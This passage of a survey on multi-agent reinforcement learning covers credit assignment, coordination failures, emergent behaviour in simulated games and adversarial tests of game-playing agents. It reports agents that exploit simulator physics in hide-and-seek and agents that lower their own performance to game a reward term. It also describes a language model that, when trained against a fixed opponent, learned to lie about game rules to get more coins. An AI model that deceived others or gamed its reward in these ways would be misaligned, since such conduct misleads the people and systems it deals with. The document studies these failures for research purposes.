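Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles between equal sides. A separate policy controlled each unit and could see only as far as the unit could shoot. They compared COMA with a version that used an ordinary baseline and with a hand-written rule (run forward, then attack one enemy at a time). These are the percentages of battles won, with averages over 35 training runs for the two learning methods:

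| Units on each side | COMA, average | COMA, best | Ordinary baseline, average | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 98 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 95 | 71 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 98 | 76 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 65 | 39 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline helped on every map, though by only four points on the first. On the last map, the only one with mixed units, the average COMA team did worse than the hand-written rule, and the best team barely beat it.

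Albrecht and colleagues cite later studies in which COMA's baseline varied widely and its value estimates were inconsistent, which made training unstable and sometimes led to poor results. One likely reason is that the baseline depends on estimates for actions the agents did not take in that situation, and the critic may have been trained on few examples of them.

### Dividing the team's value

Another group of methods learns to split the team's value into one part per agent. The simplest, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the parts add up:

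$$Q(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n).$$

Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the shared return. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own part. The sum is largest when each part is as large as possible, so these separate choices form the best joint action if the sum predicts the return accurately.

VDN estimates a team's value by adding up a separate value for each agent. This sum can't be accurate when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. Suppose two robots get a reward of 10 if both lift and 0 otherwise. The closest a sum can get is 7.5 when both lift, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. Albrecht and colleagues trained VDN on a game with these rewards and got almost exactly those numbers. The agents still chose to lift, since 7.5 was the highest value. But when one agent first had to choose between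 this game and another whose best reward was 9, it chose the other, because VDN valued this game at about 7.5 instead of 10.

A popular successor, QMIX, replaces the sum with a learned function that must rise whenever any agent's part rises. It represented the game correctly and earned the 10. It also outperformed VDN and independent learners, on average over five runs, on a foraging task with two robots. However, the parts don't necessarily measure what each agent contributed, because training only requires the combined value to be right.

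Cooperative game theory has a rule for dividing a reward exactly, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and record how much the reward rises when agent $i$ joins. Its share is the average rise over all possible joining orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

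where $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ would earn without the others. In the foraging task, the two successful robots get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. If either of two robots could have lifted an item alone and both did so, each again gets 1/2, whereas each difference reward would be 0 because neither robot was necessary.

Calculating the shares exactly requires the value of every possible group of robots. There are 1,024 groups for ten robots and over a billion for thirty, so practical methods estimate the shares from a sample of groups. Someone must also decide what the absent robots would be doing, which is the same problem as choosing the default action.

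Rewarding agents with their Shapley shares can also reduce what the team earns. Suppose robot 2 earns nothing alone, and robot 1 must choose between two ways of working. The first earns 4 with or without robot 2, and the second earns 6 with robot 2 but nothing without it. Robot 1's share is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so it picks the first, and the team earns 4 instead of 6. Difference rewards that compare each choice with robot 1 doing nothing would be 4 and 6, so robot 1 would pick the second.

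The same problem arises in teams of language models, where *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls credit assignment the central bottleneck to self-improvement. In this system, a language model reads the record of a whole episode and describes how each agent helped or hurt, and further model calls rewrite each agent's instructions. In a game where a row of pistons moves a ball, the system's lead over the best alternative grew from 3.7 points with ten pistons to 8.6 with twenty, which fits the idea that credit assignment matters more in larger teams. However, these are the developers' own results, and the model that assigns credit can misjudge what caused what. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model, used a simpler method, freezing the subagents while they trained the lead agent.

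### The climbing game

Even with accurate credit, a team can miss its best joint action. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with the climbing game, in which two agents always receive the same reward. The margins of this table give each action's average reward when the partner picks at random:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Agent 1's average |
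|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Agent 2's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. But early in training both agents explore roughly at random, and against a random partner C is the only action with a positive average reward. Both agents therefore move to C, which yields 5. Agent 2 then finds that B yields 6 against C and switches. Agent 1 then finds that B yields 7 against B and switches too. They stay there because an agent that tries A alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in their experiments.

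At this point, agent 1 would prefer A only if it expected agent 2 to play A often. If agent 2 plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, A yields $41p - 30$ on average and C yields $6 - 6p$, so A is better only when $p$ exceeds 36/47, or about 77%.

In a pattern called relative overgeneralisation, agents drift towards actions that work tolerably well with many partner actions and away from one that works very well with the right partner action. *A Very Condensed Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2020) lists it, along with credit assignment, among the problems that make learning with several agents fundamentally harder.

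Better information about the rewards did not fix the problem. Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that observed each other's actions and learned a separate value for every pair of actions. These agents can learn that the reward is 11 when both choose A, but they still choose according to what their partner usually does, and they performed much like agents that ignored each other. Claus and Boutilier proved that, under suitable conditions, both kinds of agent eventually settle in an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

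The remedies for credit assignment don't solve this problem either. COMA's baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, which is towards C when the partner acts at random. With random exploration, VDN's additive fit ranks each action by its average reward, shown in the table's margins. Albrecht and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on this game, and VDN ended with a reward of 5 and QMIX with 6. VDN's estimate of the reward for two As was −8.8, although the true reward is 11.

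Optimism about the partner does help. If each agent judges an action by the best reward it could bring, A is worth 11 to both and they choose it. This fails when several joint actions are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's "penalty game", both agents receive 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the second, and −10 if one chooses the first and the other the third. Optimistic agents rated the first and third actions equally and kept failing to choose the same one. In experiments that Claus and Boutilier describe as preliminary, agents that also weighed how likely their partner was to match them reached one of the two best outcomes every time.

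In lenient learning, a gentler version, agents ignore many low rewards at first and fewer as training goes on. But when rewards vary by chance, an optimistic agent may mistake a lucky result for good coordination.

Pareto actor-critic, a more recent method, trains each agent as if its teammates will do whatever is best for it, which is reasonable when the same outcome is best for all of them. Albrecht and colleagues report that it reached the reward of 11 in the climbing game, while a standard method with a central critic reached only 7. In a foraging task where collecting an item took two robots and a failed solo attempt carried a penalty of 0.6, robots trained with the standard method learned never to try, while those trained with Pareto actor-critic learned to collect the item. But the method has to search over the teammates' joint actions, and nobody has yet found a good way to do that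 for large teams.

### When the group reward is wrong

All of these methods help agents earn the reward as written, so if the designer has written the wrong reward, the methods help agents exploit it. A difference reward, for instance, shows each robot how much its own part of an exploit adds to the flawed total.

Group rewards can also contain mistakes that no test of a single agent would reveal. Suppose ten robots are rewarded for the number of parcels at a loading dock. Each robot can bring three, and more than 20 parcels at once block the lorries. Six or fewer robots cause no trouble, so the count looks like a good measure of what the designer wants. When all ten work, 30 parcels arrive and nothing leaves. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of failure accidental steering. In his model, the agents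 together can push the measure past the point where it stops tracking the goal, although none could do so alone. This can happen without any agent being hostile or badly trained.

Manheim argues that multi-agent failures are more complex than single-agent ones and potentially harder to mitigate. Each agent's policy relies on approximate, often implicit assumptions about how the others behave. He suspects that self-play is especially prone to reinforcing errors in these assumptions, because the feedback comes from the same flawed model. For example, agents trained against each other in simulated hide-and-seek exploited flaws in the simulator's physics.

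The stag hunt shows why agents may keep their old behaviour after the designer corrects the reward. Lowering the payoff for hare to 1 steers untrained hunters towards stag, but it doesn't change two hunters who have already learned to hunt only hare. Each would still get 1 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Similarly, two robots rewarded for each handover might learn to pass one parcel back and forth. If the designer then rewards only deliveries that need both robots, the first to set off for the dock gets no reward while the other waits for the next handover.

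Other parties may also adapt to the correction. Manheim's example is an electricity market that sets prices by a known formula. A plant owner can use the formula to schedule maintenance so that prices move in its favour, and Manheim says Enron did this legally. If the formula changed, the owner could calculate a new schedule.

Manheim uses definitions, toy models and examples to show how repairs can fail, but these don't show how often that happens. A designer who controls every agent can make a fairly reliable repair by correcting the reward and retraining the whole team from scratch, though this takes another training run. No single designer can do that when the agents belong to different owners.

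## What simulated experiments produced instead of the intended behaviour

In the payoff tables used so far, an agent cooperates or defects by picking a row. In most real tasks, it has to learn a long sequence of moves to do either, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. From 2017 to 2019, teams at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents in simulated worlds that required such sequences, and the agents often learned behaviour that nobody had intended.

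### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues put two agents in a small grid world called Gathering. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a set number of steps. Agents could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while, but the hits themselves did not change either agent's reward. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of its environment.

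After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were short. The reward included no term for the other agent, but firing could increase an agent's reward because it could collect all the apples while its rival was gone.

To check whether this was a social dilemma, the researchers took policies from the peaceful settings as "cooperation" and policies from the aggressive settings as "defection", and played them against each other. This gives four average returns: $R$ when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, and $T$ and $S$ for the defector and the cooperator when they meet. The game is a social dilemma if

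$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if $T > R$ (greed), $P > S$ (fear) or both. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas.

In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture or that distance was larger. Some pairs met up before hunting. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

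Gathering and Wolfpack both produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, but giving the agents larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to larger networks helping the agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. That was defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone.

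Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. An engineer who enlarges the network or raises the discount factor to improve performance may therefore also change how the agents treat each other, and the payoff table would not show this change.

### Rewarding agents for fairness

A natural response is to give agents some concern for one another. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tried this with groups of five agents in two games that later researchers have reused.

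In Cleanup, agents collect apples from a field, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean waste out of a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby grows a new one with probability 0.05 per step, an average wait of 20 steps. With one apple nearby, the average wait is 200 steps, and with none, the apple never returns. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a group that strips the field early gets little afterwards. In both games, an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

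Agents trained by a standard single-agent method did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward using a formula from behavioural economics. If $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earned and there are $N$ agents, it receives

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for having more. The researchers loosely call these penalties envy and guilt. Because agents earn rewards at different times, the version for these games compares running totals that give less weight to older rewards.

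The best results came with an envy weight of $\alpha = 5$ and a guilt weight of $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose one agent has 10 apples and the other four have 2 each. Guilt lowers the rich agent's reward by only 0.4, while envy lowers each poor agent's reward by 10, from 2 to −8. If a poor agent gives up 1 to fine the rich one, it falls slightly behind the other three poor agents, but its reward still rises to about −3.3. Envious agents therefore have a reason to punish, although the fine earns them no apples.

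The guilt term helped mainly in Cleanup and the envy term mainly in Harvest. In Cleanup, guilty agents did well, and in a typical group two of the five cleaned steadily while the others ate. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others when they over-harvested.

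Harvest was a partial success. The apples lasted, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines, so a designer who tracked only the state of the field would have overrated the result. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because agents without it could exploit agents with it. A designer would need to know in advance which kind of dilemma the agents will face and who else will be in the group.

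When the researchers delayed the fairness penalties, the benefit disappeared. The penalties therefore seem to help largely because they arrive at the moment of overuse, long before the apples run out.

### Hide-and-seek and its loopholes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. They could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Seekers stood still for the first 40% of each game. After that, hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. There was no reward for touching objects.

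The agents trained by self-play, and each team's new strategy gave the other a reason to change:

| Episodes of training, about | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

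Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but agents then learned to ride boxes, or "box surf". The simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it took the box with it.

The agents found other loopholes. Packt Hub reports that hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers launched themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When nothing penalised leaving the area, hiders would in rare cases pick up a box and run away with it endlessly. The final version of the game gave agents a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the area. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit the environment or its physics engine.

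The reward was sensible in all these cases. Seekers were supposed to find hiders, and box surfing helped them do it. The mistake was in the simulation. Because a real robot can't surf on a box, an engineer couldn't use such a policy on real robots, however high its score.

One variant of the game produced unintended behaviour without any flaw in the physics. Three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the opening phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which also satisfied the reward. Baker and colleagues also varied a penalty that kept hiders away from the walls, but the hiders built the trap in every version. Without the penalty, they learned it in half the time. When the penalty applied for the whole game, they took twice as long and learned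 to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box.

Skills from the game also transferred poorly. The researchers gave trained hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and let them continue learning. On three tasks, these agents did slightly better than agents learning from scratch. On another, which required building a shelter around a fixed object, they learned slightly more slowly, even though they had built shelters throughout most of their training.

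### Language models that learn to be greedy

The agents in these experiments started with random networks. Language models start with habits learned from human text and from training that rewards polite, helpful answers, so they might avoid the same outcomes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

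- In the **repeated Prisoner's Dilemma**, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The researchers called the actions A and B, so that models would be less likely to recognise the game.
- In **Split No-Comm**, players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values.
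- In **Trust-and-Split**, they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want.

If the requests in the last two games add up to more than is available, the players share the items in proportion to what they asked for. In Trust-and-Split, two players who both ask for all ten coins get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets coins worth 100, and the average rises to 50. Hands change from round to round, so both players earn more over time if each asks for nothing when it has the losing hand.

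The training method was a standard one for language models, applied to each player separately. The model played several complete games with the same random events. At each turn, the algorithm compared the reward the player went on to earn with the average at that point in the other games, and made the model more likely to repeat moves that did better than average. Each player's reward was only its own payoff.

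Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model initially earned more reward than two defectors would, but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while and then collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands truthfully but still requested all the coins.

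The evidence that training destroys cooperative habits is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Llama and Gemma cooperated little in the splitting games before training.

Training against a fixed opponent produced deception. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters played Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, said that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and asked for most of them. The larger model accepted. The Qwen model had been rewarded only for collecting valuable coins, not for lying. The same deception worked on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, though the researchers had the budget for only one training run against it. Both opponents are 2025 models and ran with low reasoning effort,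 so more careful models might well notice the deception.

Piche and colleagues also tried the obvious fix of rewarding each player for the sum of both payoffs. The models cooperated almost perfectly with each other, earning 49.9 of a possible 50 points per round. But against greedy models they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. A shared reward is reasonable when one designer controls both players, but it leaves those players defenceless against models trained by anyone else.

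### Opponent shaping

Another approach is to train agents that make cooperation worthwhile for others. This is the idea behind opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns.

The first such method, LOLA, dates from 2018. It assumes that the opponent improves its policy by small gradient steps. At each update, the agent calculates how its own policy would affect the opponent's next step, and adjusts its policy to make that step favourable. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA can't be used for language models with billions of parameters.

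Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper method. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average in that situation:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and treats the opponent's policy as fixed. Duque and colleagues instead assume that the opponent prefers actions with a higher expected return $Q$, choosing each with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. That return depends partly on how agent 1 will respond, so agent 1 can influence which actions the opponent chooses by changing its own responses.

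Including this effect adds one term to agent 1's learning rule. After an approximation that drops the normalising constant in the opponent's probabilities, agent 1 can train as usual, with its advantage at time $t$ replaced by

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for agent 1, and $A^2_t$ measures whether the current moves are good for agent 2. The new term is the product of the two, so it favours actions that help agent 2 when things have gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 when they have gone badly.

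Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for agent 2. Ordinary training would discourage agent 1 from cooperating. If agent 1's recent advantages add up to +2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 2.7, so the total is 1.7 and training encourages cooperation. If they add up to −2 because agent 2 has been defecting, the total is −3.7 and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would. This produces a policy much like tit-for-tat, which Duque and colleagues observed in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma over ten training runs.

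They also used the Coin Game, where an agent gets +1 for picking up any coin but loses 3 whenever the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, and a partner that always defected couldn't exploit them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which adds one such product for every other agent.

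Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term is zero when the agents are already at an equilibrium, so the method doesn't disturb equilibria, even bad ones. For example, two agents that always defect are at an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will leave it.

### How well it works for language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models by also having each model play about half its training games against earlier versions of itself. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Greedy" models were trained on their own payoff, and "summed" models on the sum of both players' payoffs.

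| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed | Summed | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The aligned models recovered most of what had been lost to greedy play, and they lost little to greedy opponents. They also took somewhat more than their share from the trusting models. Similarly, in Split No-Comm they reached 86% of the best possible joint result with each other, but against an opponent that always cooperated they earned 134 and it earned 103. This would be a flaw to someone who wants an agent that treats others fairly. The method trains an agent to get a good result for itself, and the agent cooperates because doing so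 usually improves that result.

A harder test is to train a new model against an aligned one whose policy is frozen. In Trust-and-Split, the new model found no way to exploit the aligned one and learned to cooperate. This is much better evidence than a match against a few fixed opponents, although a stronger learner might still find a weakness.

When the researchers removed only the extra term, every run ended in greedy play. Removing the earlier versions from training also led to greedy play in Split No-Comm. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

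Two of the eight runs ended up greedy despite the method. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down and the model's outputs became malformed. All of their games have only two players.

Training also requires the other player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. The finished model doesn't need them, but two firms training agents separately would have to guess each other's rewards or train against a simulated stand-in.

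Agents can also game the extra term, a problem familiar from other reward designs. The term was meant to encourage cooperation, but a product of two numbers is positive when both are negative. When $\beta$ was too large, agents learned to do badly, making their own advantages negative, because this increased the product.

### How far to trust benchmark scores

The experiments above were designed to study conflict. But most work in the field tries to raise scores on standard cooperative tasks, and a high score on those tasks may mean less than it seems to.

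One reason is that results depend on the task. COMA would have looked much better in a paper that left out the one StarCraft map where its average team lost to the hand-written rule. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) addresses this by comparing algorithms across a range of tasks. In 2021, Yu and colleagues reported that the single-agent algorithm PPO did about as well as specialised multi-agent methods on several popular benchmarks. This result means engineers can start with a simple method. It also suggests that some earlier comparisons used weak baselines, or that the benchmarks didn't require much of what the specialised methods add.

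A small number of training runs can also hide failures. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs for hide-and-seek. If one run in four fails, as in the language-model experiment, three runs will all succeed 42% of the time and five runs 24% of the time, so a researcher could easily publish a clean result for a method that fails regularly. In 2022, Gorsane and colleagues reviewed how papers evaluate cooperative MARL, found the methods inconsistent from paper to paper, and proposed a standard protocol.

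Average reward can also fail to show what the agents are doing. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against box surfing, so someone looking only at the score could have concluded that they had learned nothing useful. Hughes and colleagues reported total reward, equality and sustainability separately because no single number described how a group was doing.

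If a simulated battle always begins with the same units in the same places, a team can score reliably well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. Ellis and colleagues found this problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, one of the field's most widely used benchmarks. Policies that used almost no information about what the units could see, and relied mainly on how much time had passed, still won a good share of battles on some maps. Their replacement, SMACv2, varies the units and starting positions so that a team has to respond to what its units see.

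In hide-and-seek, the agents' progress depended on how much the environment varied. They went through all six stages of strategy when walls, team sizes and starting positions were random, but only the first two when there were no walls and everything else was fixed.

Varying the map doesn't help if the agents rely on each other's habits. Two robots that always trained together may learn that one goes left and the other right, without checking where the other is. Tessera and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the success of current methods comes from brittle conventions like this. In their experiments, agents that had learned together failed with partners that didn't adapt to them. Agents trained with the same algorithms learned to use their observations when the task required it, so Tessera and colleagues blame the design of the benchmarks more than the algorithms. Researchers have studied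 the same weakness in the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked by pairing agents from separate training runs.

### From simulated failures to real ones

A simulated failure is good evidence that a failure is possible. In the language-model experiment, three model families lost their cooperative habits in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is enough to reject the general assumption, reasonable before the experiment, that models with such habits would keep them under ordinary training.

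Simulation is also good for finding causes, because researchers can change one thing and rerun the experiment, which they cannot do with a real market or a city's traffic. Leibo and colleagues changed how fast apples grew back, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, and Piche and colleagues removed one term from the learning rule. In each case the agents' behaviour changed.

But these experiments can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere, because the researchers chose games in which selfish play leads to a bad result for everyone. Every model became greedy in three such games, but that doesn't establish how many real tasks resemble them. The same question applies to simulations of pricing algorithms. Even when a real task is clearly a social dilemma, it matters which simulated game it resembles, since larger networks made agents more hostile in Gathering and less hostile in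 Wolfpack.

An engineer who wants to estimate the failure rate in a particular warehouse has to simulate that warehouse and train the team many times. Even if 30 runs all succeed, the true failure rate could be almost 10%, and that figure applies to the real warehouse only as far as the simulator matches it.

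## Adversarial tests of agents that had beaten strong human players

Success in training doesn't show how an agent would do against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. Agents trained by self-play have beaten world-class human players, but those players had only a few games in which to look for weaknesses.

### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(p', p)$ be the average payoff to an opponent that plays policy $p'$ against a fixed policy $p$. Let $v$ be the value of the game, meaning what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of $p$ is

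$$e(p) = \max_{p'} u(p', p) - v.$$

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is zero. Suppose an agent that always plays rock faces ten opponents. Nine of them play scissors 50% of the time, rock 30% and paper 20%, so the agent beats each of them on average. The agent's exploitability is still 1, the highest possible, because the tenth opponent always plays paper and wins every game.

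An agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of only 1/4. But its average payoff in this tournament is about 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the agent that always plays rock, so the tournament ranks the more exploitable agent higher. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about tests against fixed opponents and calculates exact best responses instead.

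Exploitability cannot be calculated exactly in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states. Researchers instead train an opponent against the fixed policy and measure how often it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. If two Go programs play each colour equally often, $v$ is zero, so a policy that loses 97% of games to the opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If the opponent fails to win, that is much weaker evidence about the policy, because a better-trained opponent might succeed.

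### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of self-play, with 80% of games against the newest version of the program and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and not all of its items.

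OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one bot. To find out whether the same was true of OpenAI Five, it let the public play against the program for four days. Irpan (2019) predicted in a blog post that somebody would find an unorthodox strategy that OpenAI Five handled badly. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI switched off the program's learning for the event, so every team faced a fixed policy.

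The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Berner and colleagues included 3,140 games that people abandoned among the wins. The program won 99.0% of the remaining games.

One team won ten games in a row. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would do that about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so this team had evidently found a strategy that worked. ONE Esports describes how the team played. It advanced along one of the map's three lanes and avoided group fights, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily. It killed the computer-controlled soldiers that marched on its base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no soldiers are near. Players used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and they bought items that destroy buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient.

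According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that works on hand-programmed bots. This seems fair, since only a handful of teams won even two games in a row. But the 99.4% win rate is an average over thousands of teams, most of which had not found the strategy, so it would poorly predict the results of games against a team that had.

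### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind designed AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with weaknesses of this kind in mind. *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how an agent in self-play can keep improving against its current self while forgetting how to beat earlier versions. Its strategy may cycle, as if from rock to paper to scissors and back, much like the learners that circle an equilibrium in theory. Training against a mixture of all past versions is a standard remedy, but DeepMind found that it didn't produce strong enough agents.

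DeepMind therefore trained a "league" of agents with different goals. The main agents were trained to beat every other agent, while "exploiters" were trained only to expose the main agents' weaknesses. The agents started from policies that imitated human games, because some good strategies are hard to discover from scratch.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server, but Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, said he could spot some of its weaknesses. AlphaStar had been trained against exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's had been, which suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some.

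### Adversarial policies in simulated robot contests

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. They kept the policy of the robot under attack, the "victim", fixed and trained a new opponent, the "adversary", only to beat it. The adversary could play against the victim any number of times, but its training did not use the victim's network weights.

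Freezing the victim makes the adversary's task much easier. If the victim's policy is $\pi_v$, the adversary's environment changes from state to state according to

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

which does not change during training. Non-stationarity disappears, and an ordinary single-agent algorithm can learn to win. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, or less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

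In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary learned to lie on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false view in which the blocker always stood at its starting point. These are the percentages of contests that the blocker won:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner has the false view |
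|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47 | 78 |
| Adversary | 86 | 1 or less |

Seeing the adversary made the runner fall, although seeing a normal blocker helped it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the falls, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

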